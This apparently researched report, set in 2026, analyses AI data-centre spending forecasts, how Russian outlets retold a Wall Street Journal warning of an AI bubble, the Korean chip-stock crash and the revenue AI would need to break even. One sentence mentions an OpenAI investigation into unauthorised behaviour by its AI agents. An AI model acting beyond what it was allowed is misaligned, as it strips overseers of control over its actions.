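McKinsey has raised its forecast of American demand. McKinsey's *The Global Race to Power AI and Manufacturing is Accelerating in 2026* (2026), a set of slides for a conference of state energy officials, gave a base case of 96 GW in 2030, with a range of 81 to 114 GW. *Powering AI* later gave 121 GW, above the top of that range. The definitions may differ slightly, but other forecasters also raised their figures. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* (2026) raised its figure for 2030 by 52% in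 July, to 118 GW. At the example's price of $33.5 billion per gigawatt, McKinsey's extra 25 GW would cost over $800 billion. Yet McKinsey has kept its worldwide total at $7 trillion, which is probably out of date given its own view of demand.

### Spending in 2026 against McKinsey's path

Full accounts for 2026 were not available in early December, but estimates suggest that AI spending is running above McKinsey's baseline. The rough path worked out above puts AI spending at about $650 billion in 2026. Lee and Greenbaum's estimate of $765 billion is nearly a fifth higher, and Goldman Sachs's August estimate of $1 trillion is about 50% higher. Goldman's estimate would roughly match McKinsey's accelerated scenario, if spending in that scenario followed the same pattern over time.

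The $1 trillion estimate has a wider scope. Goldman's economists began with American hyperscalers' capital expenditure and subtracted what they had spent in 2022, treating nearly all of the increase as AI spending. They then added other companies with a stake in AI, including Asian ones. Some of these are probably chip makers building factories, whose cost McKinsey counts only through the price of the chips. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other trade and government statistics, also gave about $1 trillion. They support the size of the AI boom as Goldman defines it, but they don't show a 50% overshoot of McKinsey's narrower measure.

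McKinsey's path implies about $900 billion of spending on data centres of all kinds in 2026, and the evidence on this total is more mixed. In October, Bank of America put the year's spending at $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026), and Dell'Oro expected nearly as much. PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* gives a lower figure than McKinsey's, roughly $800 billion, but covers only 46 countries. The total is probably somewhat above McKinsey's baseline, with AI accounting for all of the excess.

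Companies could easily be ahead of the forecast in spending but behind it in gigawatts built. Some of the extra money only covers higher prices, as with Amazon's memory chips, and companies can spend money long before a data centre opens. McKinsey warns in *Colocation data centers* that delays over permits, grid connections and local opposition could affect up to half of the capacity due to open worldwide in 2026.

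The growth in forecasts may have paused late in the year. According to Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, Wall Street analysts were trimming their estimates for the build-out by mid-November, even as companies that rent out AI chips reported customers lined up for years. The cuts would have to be deep to bring spending back to McKinsey's baseline of $6.7 trillion for all data centres, which is about 1% of the world's economic output per year. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment alone to reach 0.9% in 2026 and 1.3% in 2027.

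## How did the warning spread, and what changed in the retelling?

On the afternoon of Sunday 2 August 2026, five Russian outlets published summaries of the Journal's article within 85 minutes. RT was first, at 14:55 Moscow time, followed by Life.ru at 15:15, Вести (Vesti) at 15:34, РИА Новости (RIA Novosti) at 16:14 and the radio station Говорит Москва (Govorit Moskva) at 16:20. Life.ru's page shows 12:15 because it uses universal time, three hours behind Moscow.

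The Azerbaijani site Зеркало.az (Zerkalo) posted its version at 18:39 Moscow time. The Russian news service Sputnik published a Chinese version, *媒体* (2026), at 20:27 (1:27 on Monday in Beijing). The trade magazine Внешнеэкономические связи (Foreign Economic Relations) published the last version that day, at 21:35.

The only English retelling to surface is *AI spending heads toward $7 trillion* (2026), which the Turkish outlet Harici published on Monday at 13:35 Moscow time. Seven of these nine versions are in Russian, so the warning spread mainly in that language. That is partly to be expected, since English-language outlets have less reason to summarise an article their readers can open for themselves.

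### Where the versions came from

The nine versions probably go back to only three or four readings of the Journal.

One of those readings was by TASS, the Russian state news agency. Зеркало.az does not credit an agency, but one of its quotations contains an editor's note signed "TASS". Its page data show a last edit at 17:03 Moscow time, an hour and a half before publication, so TASS must have released its item by then. The TASS item has not been found, and there is no sign that RT drew on it. RT names McKinsey, gives the period as "by 2030" and calls the spending worldwide, while Зеркало.az includes none of these details.

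RT, Life.ru and Вести seem to share a source. Their sentences about McKinsey's estimate differ by only a word or two. Life.ru and Вести also open in the same way, with companies that may run into trouble because of "huge investments" in AI. They can't have worked from RT alone, because Life.ru mentions the Korean chip makers and Вести mentions the danger zone, and RT mentions neither. All three may have used a fuller Russian summary from before 14:55. A simpler explanation is that the later two borrowed a line from RT and took the rest from the Journal. Harici resembles this group in writing of companies and McKinsey, and it describes the fall in the Korean shares almost exactly as Life.ru does.

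РИА Новости appears to have made its own translation, because its quotations match those from TASS in meaning but not in wording. Sputnik then translated РИА Новости's text sentence by sentence and kept the ellipsis in the long quotation. Говорит Москва published six minutes after РИА Новости and used nearly the same words about costs and productivity. But it also reported that gains elsewhere were offsetting the fall in AI shares, which РИА Новости had omitted, so it must have had another source.

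РИА Новости and TASS translated the Journal's warning separately, and both place the $7 trillion in the next four years. Their agreement is better evidence of the original wording than several copies of one translation would be, so the Journal probably gave that period itself. That would make the error the Journal's, because McKinsey's total starts in 2025.

Neither translation names McKinsey, even in the sentence that contains its number. The Journal may have linked to the estimate without naming its source, and other outlets may have followed the link and added the name. Harici links the figure to McKinsey's March 2026 article for equipment makers. The Journal may have used the same page, or Harici's editors may have found it themselves.

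### The versions compared

| Outlet | Who or what is in danger | Names McKinsey | Keeps the productivity condition | Says AI borrowing is growing | Reassuring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | The world economy | Yes | Yes | No | One sentence |
| Life.ru | Companies | Yes | Yes | No | Most of it |
| Вести | Companies | Yes | Yes | No | Half a sentence |
| РИА Новости | "We" | No | Yes | Yes | None |
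| Говорит Москва | The world economy | No | Yes | No | One sentence |
| Зеркало.az | The United States | No | Yes | Yes | Half a sentence |
| Sputnik | "We" | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Внешнеэкономические связи | The global economy | No | Yes | No | Part, recast as a worry |
| Harici | Companies | Yes | Yes | No | Most of it |

Every outlet kept the condition that AI spending will do harm if productivity growth does not justify it, but none put it in the headline. RT's headline, for example, was that AI investment may lead to a new financial bubble, without the caveat that this depends on what the investment produces. Life.ru weakened the consequence, writing that the investments "may prove excessive" if productivity disappoints, while the other outlets warned of serious damage to the economy.

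Far fewer outlets repeated the point about debt. The Journal thought an AI bust would hit the financial system because of the growing use of borrowed money, and only РИА Новости, Sputnik and Зеркало.az passed this on. Several of the others mention a threat to the financial system without saying where it would come from. Life.ru and Harici explain that recent bubbles did little harm because they involved little credit, but they don't say that AI companies are borrowing more. РИА Новости reports the borrowing but leaves out the point about recent bubbles, so none of these three gives readers the full comparison.

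### Who is heading into danger

The Journal's writer most likely wrote "we". РИА Новости includes the word in its quotation, and the punctuation in Зеркало.az also suggests it, because "the United States" comes just before the quotation, which starts with the words for "are now approaching". An editor would do that to replace a pronoun that makes no sense coming from a Russian agency. "The United States" is a fair guess at what an American newspaper means by "we", though the writer could also have meant investors, or everyone.

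The word "companies" is a bigger change. A warning that companies may be in trouble concerns their shareholders and lenders, but the Journal warned that the damage could spread well beyond them.

The reports also differed on which economy was at risk. In the quotations published by РИА Новости and TASS, AI spending could seriously harm "the economy", with no country named. Говорит Москва has "the world economy" in the same sentence, also inside quotation marks. Зеркало.az refers to the American economy in its opening paragraph.

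Зеркало.az also presents worldwide spending as American. It opens with "huge US investments" in AI and then reports that $7 trillion "is planned" for data centres over the next four years, without mentioning any other country. McKinsey expected less than $3 trillion of that to go to the United States, so a reader of Зеркало.az would think the American share was more than twice McKinsey's figure. "Planned" is also wrong, because McKinsey was estimating how much investment would be needed.

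### How soon and how certain

Вести's headline said the bubble "may soon burst", but nothing in the article supports "soon". The article gives no date for a collapse, and its last sentence about the Journal's piece says analysts warn of long-term risks. The headline also presents the bubble as a fact, while the article says AI would become one only if productivity falls short.

The magazine Внешнеэкономические связи changed the timing in another way. It said the Journal had warned that investment had already reached "alarming" levels, whereas the two direct translations place the danger in the future. Its headline raises the prospect of a financial collapse, but the magazine gives only an "astronomical sum" instead of the $7 trillion, so readers have no number to check.

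The outlets also differed on how likely a market-wide crash was. RT and Life.ru omit the forecast. Говорит Москва says a large crash will come "sooner or later". Внешнеэкономические связи reports that experts "do not rule out" that one is inevitable, a phrase that could fit almost any opinion. The direct translations contain two separate claims, that some bubble will one day bring down the whole market and that AI spending could hurt the economy if it does not pay off. Harici combines them, calling a collapse inevitable if productivity gains fail to appear.

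РИА Новости made a similar link, reporting in its headline and opening sentence that AI investment is creating a bubble that will bring down the market. The quotation below them is cut, so the link may be the agency's own. A two-point summary above the article, written by the agency's own AI system, more cautiously describes a bubble "capable of" bringing down the market, but leaves out the debt.

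### What happened to the good news

RT, Вести, Говорит Москва and Зеркало.az cut the reassuring part of the article to a remark that other shares had risen while AI shares fell. Говорит Москва said these gains made up for the losses "almost completely", Вести said "to a large extent", and Внешнеэкономические связи said only "partly". These versions can't all be faithful, and it is impossible to tell which is closest without the English text.

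Russell Napier's remark about the banks changed the most. Harici quotes him as saying that the banking system is "in superb condition", so that "there will always be enough credit available to blow the next bubble." This may be his original English or a translation back into English. Either way, it is a dry joke that healthy banks mainly help the next bubble. Life.ru replaced the bubble with "new investment waves", which made the remark reassuring. Внешнеэкономические связи kept the bubble but dropped Napier's name. Harici's version, rather than Life.ru's, is the best guide to what Napier meant.

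RT, Life.ru and Harici link to the Journal's article, so they are the easiest places to start checking these claims. РИА Новости links to the Journal's general page on AI, and Зеркало.az links to the Journal's home page.

### What the outlets added

РИА Новости ended its item with a second warning. In early July, the American news outlet NOTUS had reported that staff analysts at the US Treasury saw a high risk to the economy if an AI bubble collapsed. РИА Новости's sentence about this is almost identical to one in *В Минфине США предупредили о риске коллапса пузыря ИИ* (2026), which the Russian business news agency Прайм (Prime) had published on 6 July. Sputnik repeated the addition in Chinese. РИА Новости dates and attributes the NOTUS report, so a careful reader would not mistake it for part of the Journal's article. But the item omits the offsetting gains that other outlets mentioned and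 has the Treasury warning in their place.

Other outlets added earlier news to the story. RT ended with an earlier comment by Ivan Oseledets, dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University, that neural networks had already changed the world and were here to stay. Вести also reported that OpenAI had widened an investigation into unauthorised behaviour by its AI agents, which is unrelated to share prices. Life.ru included news about the powers of Russia's digital ministry.

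### Who owns the outlets

The Russian state owns or helps fund several of these outlets. РИА Новости lists its founder as Rossiya Segodnya, a company wholly owned by the Russian government. Sputnik names the same organisation in its page data and lists the same telephone number. Вести belongs to the broadcaster VGTRK, which the government also wholly owns. Life.ru acknowledges financial support from the digital ministry in a notice at the top of its page.

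Говорит Москва lists its founder as RU FM, a limited company, but does not say who owns that company. The articles in RT, Зеркало.az, Внешнеэкономические связи and Harici do not include a statement of ownership.

An outlet's ownership does not predict how alarming its version is. РИА Новости dropped all the reassurance, while Life.ru, which receives ministry funding, kept more of it than any other Russian-language outlet. Вести had the most misleading headline about timing, but the text beneath it was fairly restrained. None of the outlets explained what it cut or added, so the differences are not evidence of a motive.

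## Why had recent bubbles burst without sinking the whole market?

When the Journal's article appeared, its claim fitted the American market well. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, had lost about 40% since June, yet the S&P 500 had barely slipped, and on 6 October it set a new record. In South Korea, though, the crash had brought down the whole index, because two chip makers account for nearly half of it. And in November, falling AI shares helped pull the S&P 500 almost 12% below its high. Gains in other shares could protect a market only while AI made up a small enough part of it.

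### Why AI made memory chips scarce

An AI model is a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and the processor has to fetch many of these from memory for every word it produces. Fetching them can take longer than the arithmetic, so chip makers stack memory chips next to the processor and join them with thousands of connections. This design, called high-bandwidth memory, takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and laptops.

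New factories take years to build, so a jump in demand raises prices long before it raises output. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make most of the world's memory chips, and they profited enormously. South Korea's exports were more than $121.6 billion in November 2026, twice the figure a year earlier, mainly because of chips, according to *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026).

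Some estimates of this demand are too high. In *韩国“末日博士”* (许超, 2026), the South Korean economist Kim Young-ik cites a figure that American hyperscalers spend 57% of their capital expenditure on chips from Samsung and SK Hynix. That can't be right if Alphabet is at all typical, because servers of every kind make up only about 60% of its infrastructure spending, which would leave almost nothing for AI processors.

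High prices also attract competitors. China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) raised its share of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from 4% to 10% in a year, according to *Asian AI bubble bursts* (Roberts, 2026), a post on a Marxist economist's blog. Anyone who paid a high price for Samsung or SK Hynix shares was therefore betting both that AI would succeed and that the shortage would last.

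### The Korean crash

The swings began before the peak. On 8 June the Kospi fell 8.3% on fears that chip makers' profits would soon stop growing (Jun, *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*, 2026). Eleven days later it stood 25% higher, at 9,385, the peak that *Black Thursday* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) cites from an analyst at Daishin Securities. 许超 puts the peak at about 9,115, which matches the index's close on 22 June, the last before the crash began.

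| Date in 2026 | Kospi | Change on the day | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 9,385 (peak) | | |
| 23 June | 8,204 | −10.0% | Foreign investors taking profits |
| 28 July | 6,024 | −10.8% | CXMT's first day on the Shanghai stock exchange; falling American chip shares |
| 15 October | 5,554 | −7.6% | High American inflation; cost of borrowing for AI; Chinese memory |
| 25 November | 4,698 | −6.2% | Forecasts of cheaper memory in 2028; possible American tariffs |
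| 3 December | 5,518 | +3.2% | Foreign buying; a rally in power-equipment makers |

The explanations changed each time, but most came back to the same two doubts: whether AI spending would continue, and whether Chinese factories would end the shortage. One early worry was that memory had become too expensive. An analyst quoted in *Seoul Stocks Nosedive 6% on AI Profit-Taking* (2026), a report by the Indian agency IANS, warned on 26 June that chip prices would make finished products more expensive and so reduce demand for memory.

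By late November, the banks were forecasting when the shortage would end. Park (2026), in *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*, reported that Goldman Sachs expected the shortfall in DRAM to shrink from 5.1% in 2027 to 1.2% in 2028, and memory prices to fall by about 20% in 2028. An analyst at Morgan Stanley warned of a "2028 profit cliff". Goldman cut its target price for SK Hynix from 3.5 million won to 2 million, but the new target was still almost double that day's share price.

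From 27 July to 25 November, Samsung's shares lost a third of their value and SK Hynix's lost 43%. By then the Kospi had fallen to half its June peak, though it was still above its end-2025 level of about 4,200. Daishin's analyst had calculated a median fall of 43.7% in seven earlier Korean market crises, so this one was worse than most.

The Korea Exchange has two ways to slow or stop trading on such days. If a leading futures contract falls 5% and stays there for a minute, a "sidecar" suspends automated sell orders for five minutes. If the index itself falls 8% for a minute, a "circuit breaker" stops all trading for 20 minutes. Circuit breakers had been triggered ten times in South Korea in 2026 by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *韩国股市暴跌* (2026). Park counts 62 sidecars by 25 November, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. Park's total seems to include the equivalent suspensions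 of automated buy orders, since Lee Yeon-woo had counted only 27 sell-order suspensions by mid-October.

### The fall of "more than 12%"

According to retellings of the Journal's article, the Korean chip makers' shares had fallen by more than 12%. This must be a single day's loss, because the shares lost far more over the whole summer.

Two days fit the Journal's figure of more than 12%. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tanks nearly 10% to lead tech-fuelled Asia rout* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix both fell by more than 12% on 23 June, and that the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. On 28 July, Samsung fell 13.4% and SK Hynix 14.7%, and the exchange stopped trading again. The June date matches the number better, because a writer describing 28 July could have said "more than 13%". However, the July fall was only a few days old when the Journal published, which would have made it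 the more natural example. Either way, the 12% was a single day's fall, and the whole crash was much larger.

### Small investors and borrowed money

Much of the loss fell on ordinary savers. South Korea had nearly 110 million active share accounts, about two per citizen, according to The Irish Times' *South Korea's AI stock crash teaches retail investors an old market lesson* (2026). As prices fell, foreigners sold and these savers bought. On 28 July foreigners sold a net 4.98 trillion won ($3.4 billion) of shares and individuals bought 4.32 trillion won, as Lee Hyo-jin reported in *'Black Tuesday'* (2026).

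Individuals were buying again on 15 October. According to 이's *하루에 수천만원씩 날아갔다* (2026), some had trusted brokers' optimistic forecasts and could no longer decide whether to sell as their losses grew. Individuals switched to selling when the market recovered in early December. On 3 December they sold 2.4 trillion won of shares while foreigners bought for a fifth day running, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (2026). Savers who had bought in July and sold in early December took a loss, while foreigners who had sold in July bought back their shares at a lower price.

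Many people had also magnified their bets through leveraged exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Suppose investors put $100 into a fund that promises twice the daily return on SK Hynix. The fund uses borrowing or derivatives to hold the equivalent of $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, the holding drops to $180 and the investors' own money to $80. To keep the ratio at two to one, the fund now needs only $160 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth by the end of the day. Because funds of this kind sell after a fall and buy after a rise, they make both movements bigger.

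South Korean regulators saw this as part of the problem. From 31 July they required a cash deposit of at least 30 million won (about $20,500) from anyone buying leveraged funds tied to a single company, and they considered limiting such funds to 20% of a person's investments. These measures came after most of the summer's losses.

None of this had visibly hurt the Korean economy by December. Samsung reported record profits for the second quarter while its shares were falling, and exports doubled. Share prices had dropped because investors expected lower profits in 2028, which doesn't force factories to close in 2026. The Korean crash is therefore a good test of whether a fall in share prices can stay contained, but not of what would happen if AI companies stopped buying chips.

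### Situational Awareness

In the United States, the summer's rout hurt Situational Awareness, a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors) run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He named it after his 2024 essay, which argued that AI would soon surpass humans. The fund bought shares in companies that supply AI with chips, memory and computing power. It also bet against software companies such as Adobe by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

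Both bets lost money in July. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reports that four of the fund's largest holdings, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, each fell by more than 35% that month, while the software shares rose. Banks that had lent to the fund issued margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral when the shares backing a loan lose value. To stabilise itself, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at a discount.

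Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, says the fund's holdings fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion and mentions reports of leverage as high as 400%. If that means $4 of shares for each $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall in the shares would have wiped the investors out. The fund survived larger falls in its main holdings, so probably either its overall leverage was lower or its stakes in unlisted companies such as Anthropic limited its losses.

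Investors in Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but were still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures imply that $100 invested in January grew to about $540 by the end of June, then fell to $189 by the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at midyear, attracted by the earlier returns, had $35 left.

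The Journal argued that recent bubbles did little harm because they involved little credit. The collapse of Situational Awareness complicates this view, since credit played a large part in it. The lenders appear to have escaped harm because their collateral was shares, which have a market price every minute, and because a buyer with plenty of cash bought a large part of them within days. A half-built data centre would be much harder to sell that quickly.

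### Earlier bubbles of the 2020s

South Korea is the Journal's only named example in the retellings, but the decade had already produced several others that fit its description.

In January 2021 small investors organising online pushed shares in the video-game retailer GameStop from under $20 to almost $350. The price fell by nearly 90% within a month. At its peak the company was worth only about $24 billion. The S&P 500 dropped by about 3% in the last week of January, as hedge funds that had bet against GameStop sold other shares to cover their losses. The index set a new record a week later.

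The bubble in young technology companies deflated more slowly. ARK Innovation, a fund that held many of them, lost about 40% between February 2021 and the end of that year, while the S&P 500 rose by about 20%. Cryptocurrencies were a larger bubble, and their total value fell from about $3 trillion in November 2021 to less than $1 trillion at the end of 2022.

The crypto bust is the most useful of these for judging the Journal's explanation, because it destroyed some $2 trillion of paper wealth and the economy carried on. It also ruined the exchange FTX and several companies that had lent against cryptocurrencies, but most of them had lent to one another, so the losses largely stayed inside the industry. That supports the idea that a bubble's links to ordinary lenders matter more than its size. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the S&P 500 also fell by about a quarter between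 January and October 2022. Most investors blamed that fall on rising interest rates, which also hurt crypto and technology shares.

### How sector rotation protects an index

In a sector rotation, investors sell shares in one industry and buy shares in another, so the overall index moves little. Such a rotation caught Situational Awareness in July, when chip shares fell and software shares rose.

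Whether rotation works depends mostly on how much of the index the falling group makes up. Suppose an index is worth $100 and one group of companies accounts for $20 of it. If that group falls 20%, the index loses $4, and the other $80 has to gain 5% to make up for it, an ordinary gain for the stock market over a few months. If the group makes up half the index, the same fall takes away $10, and the other half has to gain 20%. The required gain grows faster than the group does, because a larger group causes a larger loss and leaves less of the index to offset it.

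The shares in this table correspond to counts of how much of the S&P 500 depends on AI, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Falling group | Share of index | Loss to index if the group falls 20% | Gain needed in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and hardware suppliers | 18% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| The ten largest companies | 38% | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| AI's "big spenders", by Axios's count | about 50% | 10% | 20% |
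| Every company with some role in AI | 62% | 12.4% | 33% |

Suppose a group of shares falls by 20% while the rest of the market rises by 5%. The index falls if the group makes up more than a fifth of it. If the rest of the market rises by 10%, the threshold is a third. If the group falls by 40%, a 5% rise elsewhere is enough to offset the loss only if the group makes up no more than 11% of the index. In July 2026, chip makers' shares were falling hardest in the American market, and their share of the index was probably still near the safe end of this range.

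The Kospi was far beyond it. But the two chip makers' weight alone doesn't explain the crash, because other Korean shares fell too. If the two made up half the index on 28 July, their losses account for about 7 of the 10.8 percentage points it fell. The remaining companies would then have lost almost 8% on average, and the Kosdaq, a separate index of smaller Korean companies, did fall 7.7%. For 25 November, the same calculation gives a loss of about 2% for the rest, close to the Kosdaq's 2.3%.

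So rotation within South Korea probably failed because foreign investors were selling Korean shares in general, a possibility the simple example leaves out. On 23 June they sold "across the board", as Jun put it in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (2026). Investors who need cash or are frightened may also sell whatever they can. Rotation requires investors to remain willing to own some kind of shares, and they can lose that willingness just when buying is needed to support an index.

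### One bubble or many?

On 16 August 2026, Fortune magazine published the view that AI is a series of bubbles. In this view, investors put money into one part of the industry at a time, such as memory, rented computing power or Chinese chips. When one bubble bursts, they move their money to the next part.

Whether groups of stocks fall together or at different times matters a great deal for an index. Suppose five AI-related groups each make up 10% of a market, and each is due to fall 40%. If they fall in different years, each fall lowers the index by 4%, and the other companies need to gain only 4.4% to offset it. If all five fall together, the index loses 20%, and the other companies need to gain 40%.

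The summer of 2026 fits this view quite well. Memory shares peaked in June and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, peaked in July, while the S&P 500 kept climbing to its October record. The view would also help explain Russell Napier's remark that sound banks can always finance another bubble.

The idea of a sequence of separate bubbles fits the autumn less well. Samsung, SK Hynix and CoreWeave had all crashed in July, and then crashed again alongside companies that had held up until then. If their bubbles had already burst, they shouldn't have crashed a second time. The parts of the AI industry also have the same few customers. If the hyperscalers cut their spending, orders for memory, processors and electrical equipment would all shrink at once, so the bubbles are less independent than the word "sequence" suggests, and a series of separate collapses can still end in a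 general one.

### From October to December

The break came in mid-October, starting in the United States. Consumer prices there had risen 3.7% in the year to September, more than investors expected, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds climbed above 5.3%. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build data centres. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds jumped to 15% (윤, 2026, *코스피·코스닥 7% 폭락 마감*), and its shares fell more than 15% on 14 October. Shares in Oracle and Dell also fell sharply.

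Seoul followed the next day, when the Kospi closed down 7.6%, its seventh daily loss in a row. (Reports of an 8% fall use the level that triggered the trading halt.) The seven days erased more than 1,100 trillion won, or about $820 billion. A few drug companies gained, including Samsung Biologics, which rose 5.5%, but they were too small to make a difference. On the same day, Japan's Nikkei lost 4.9% and Taiwan's main index 3.4%, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026). Taiwan's one-day fall did not amount to a crash, and it was unsurprising because the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors is based there.

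China's losses were much larger. By late October the STAR 50 had dropped 40% from its July high, and the CSI 300, a broad index of large Chinese companies, had dropped 20% since June. Roberts describes this as the Korean collapse spreading to China, but a shared cause seems more likely, because both Chinese indexes had started falling in the summer. CXMT's cheap memory threatened Korean profits, and similar price wars among Chinese companies were destroying those companies' profits. CXMT lost more than a quarter of its value.

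The Chinese figures also show how a market's loss depends on rotation. Roberts reports that Goldman Sachs estimated AI-related companies had grown to 42% of the value of all Chinese shares. A 40% fall in a group that size takes nearly 17% off the market on its own. The CSI 300 covers only part of that market, but its 20% loss is what one would expect if almost nothing else rose.

In the United States the S&P 500 held up for a few more weeks, then dropped 4.4% on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025. The next morning in Seoul, SK Hynix fell almost 12% in early trading on fears that AI investment was close to its peak (Park, 2026, *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix*). On 20 November the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%, taking its loss over a week to 8.6%. It was now in a "correction", a fall of more than 10% from a high (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7%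 as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*).

AI was the main cause of the market's fall, but not the only one. *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal* (Ro, 2026) also lists high interest rates, expensive energy, the midterm elections and a spate of computer outages that alarmed the public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy, though the company later reinstated him. Meanwhile, analysts' forecasts of company profits kept rising. Because the market fell for so many reasons, its fall doesn't clearly show what happens when an AI bubble bursts.

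The rest of the market still limited the losses. According to Ehsan's *The S&P 500 Is Having the Longest Losing Streak Since February 2020* (2026), a fund that holds every company in the S&P 500 in equal amounts, so that Nvidia counts for no more than a grocer, held up far better than the ordinary index fund. There was a similar gap after the recovery in late November. The S&P 500 ended the month about 6% below its record, according to Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, which has a much larger share of technology companies, was 13% below its peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%* (2026).

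The clearest example of the offset failing came on 4 December, when news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets helped send Nvidia down about 8% and other chip makers down almost as far. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported shortly before the close that more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen. The index still lost 1.5%. Investors were continuing to move money into homebuilders and grocers, but those companies are too small to make up for Nvidia's fall.

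The offset therefore held from June until early October, and only partly after that. But the Journal's forecast of a bubble that would take the whole market down had not come true by 4 December. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297, according to ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026), less than 2% below its late-July level and nearly 7% above where it started the year.

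## How much would AI have to earn to justify the spending?

AI would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year after running costs to repay the $5.2 trillion that McKinsey expected companies to spend on AI data centres by 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, the two leading model makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had combined revenue of about $27 billion, or $108 billion annualised, and both made an operating loss. But their combined revenue had grown by almost half in three months, and companies had yet to spend most of the $5.2 trillion.

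### Investors and the economy

AI could raise productivity enough to pass the Journal's test and still lose money for investors, if competition hands most of the gains to customers. Anthropic's price cuts are a small example. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters. Customers kept that money, so the economy lost nothing, but Anthropic had $600 million less to spend on computing.

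The internet helped the economy, but many of the investors who paid for its cables lost their money. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found shoppers gained a lot from e-commerce and households gained a lot from good internet access. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

Investors can also do well while the economy gains little. Suppose every car insurer pays for AI sales agents that win customers from other insurers. No insurer can stop paying without losing business, so the AI companies earn a steady profit. But drivers have no more insurance than before, and the country has used chips and electricity to move customers between insurers.

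### A break-even sum

A simple estimate of what investors need rests on four assumptions:

- Companies spend $5.2 trillion, and all of the equipment is in use at once by about 2031.
- Chips and other hardware cost 60% of that, or $3.1 trillion, and last five years.
- Power, cooling, buildings and land cost the other 40%, or $2.1 trillion, and last 20 years.
- Investors want 10% a year on the money still tied up in these assets.

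The 60/40 split between hardware and everything else comes from McKinsey. Hardware loses $0.62 trillion in value a year and everything else just over $0.10 trillion, so depreciation is about $0.73 trillion a year. Assets that lose value steadily are worth half their cost on average, so investors have an average of $2.6 trillion tied up. A 10% return on that is $0.26 trillion a year, which, added to depreciation, makes $0.99 trillion a year.

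The table shows how the total changes with the life of the hardware and the return investors want.

| Hardware life | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.27tn | $1.40tn | $1.53tn |
| 4 years | $1.01tn | $1.14tn | $1.27tn |
| 5 years | $0.86tn | $0.99tn | $1.12tn |
| 6 years | $0.75tn | $0.88tn | $1.01tn |

How much AI would have to earn depends more on how long the hardware lasts than on the assumed return. If chips last three years instead of five, AI would have to earn over $400 billion more a year, while halving the return would lower the required earnings by only $130 billion a year. With the four-year life that McKinsey assumed, AI would have to earn $1.14 trillion a year.

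Each additional trillion dollars of assets, split the same way, adds about $190 billion to what AI would have to earn each year. That comes to about $0.7 trillion a year in McKinsey's constrained scenario of $3.7 trillion, and $1.5 trillion in its accelerated scenario of $7.9 trillion.

The first assumption makes the result slightly too high, because McKinsey's total includes both older chips and their replacements, which are never in use together. With the round numbers from the earlier example of how the forecast works, the hardware running in 2030 would have cost about $2.8 trillion, not $3.1 trillion, which lowers the result by only about $80 billion.

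Customers would have to pay more than $1 trillion, because some of their money goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. If those take 30% of revenue, AI companies would need sales of about $1.4 trillion a year. The investor Tunguz reaches a similar figure, $1.35 trillion, in *The 4 Trillion Dollar AI Data Center Debt Wave*, and puts current AI revenue at roughly $150 billion. In about five years, AI sales would have to match what the world's businesses now spend on all software, which Tunguz estimates at about $1.4 trillion a year.

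Running costs could also be higher. In another post, Tunguz assumes that they take 40% of revenue, which would raise the $1.4 trillion to about $1.65 trillion. He applies the method there to $431 billion of capital expenditure, which would take $180 billion of revenue a year to pay back over five years at 5% interest, or $276 billion a year over three. The shorter period raises the required revenue proportionally more than in the table because Tunguz writes off buildings as quickly as chips.

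On McKinsey's spending path, companies will have invested about $1.2 trillion by the end of 2026. To justify that investment, AI would have to bring in about $330 billion of revenue a year, leaving about $230 billion after running costs. The requirement is not yet $1 trillion, but it is probably higher than these figures because actual spending has run ahead of McKinsey's path.

### What AI earned in 2026

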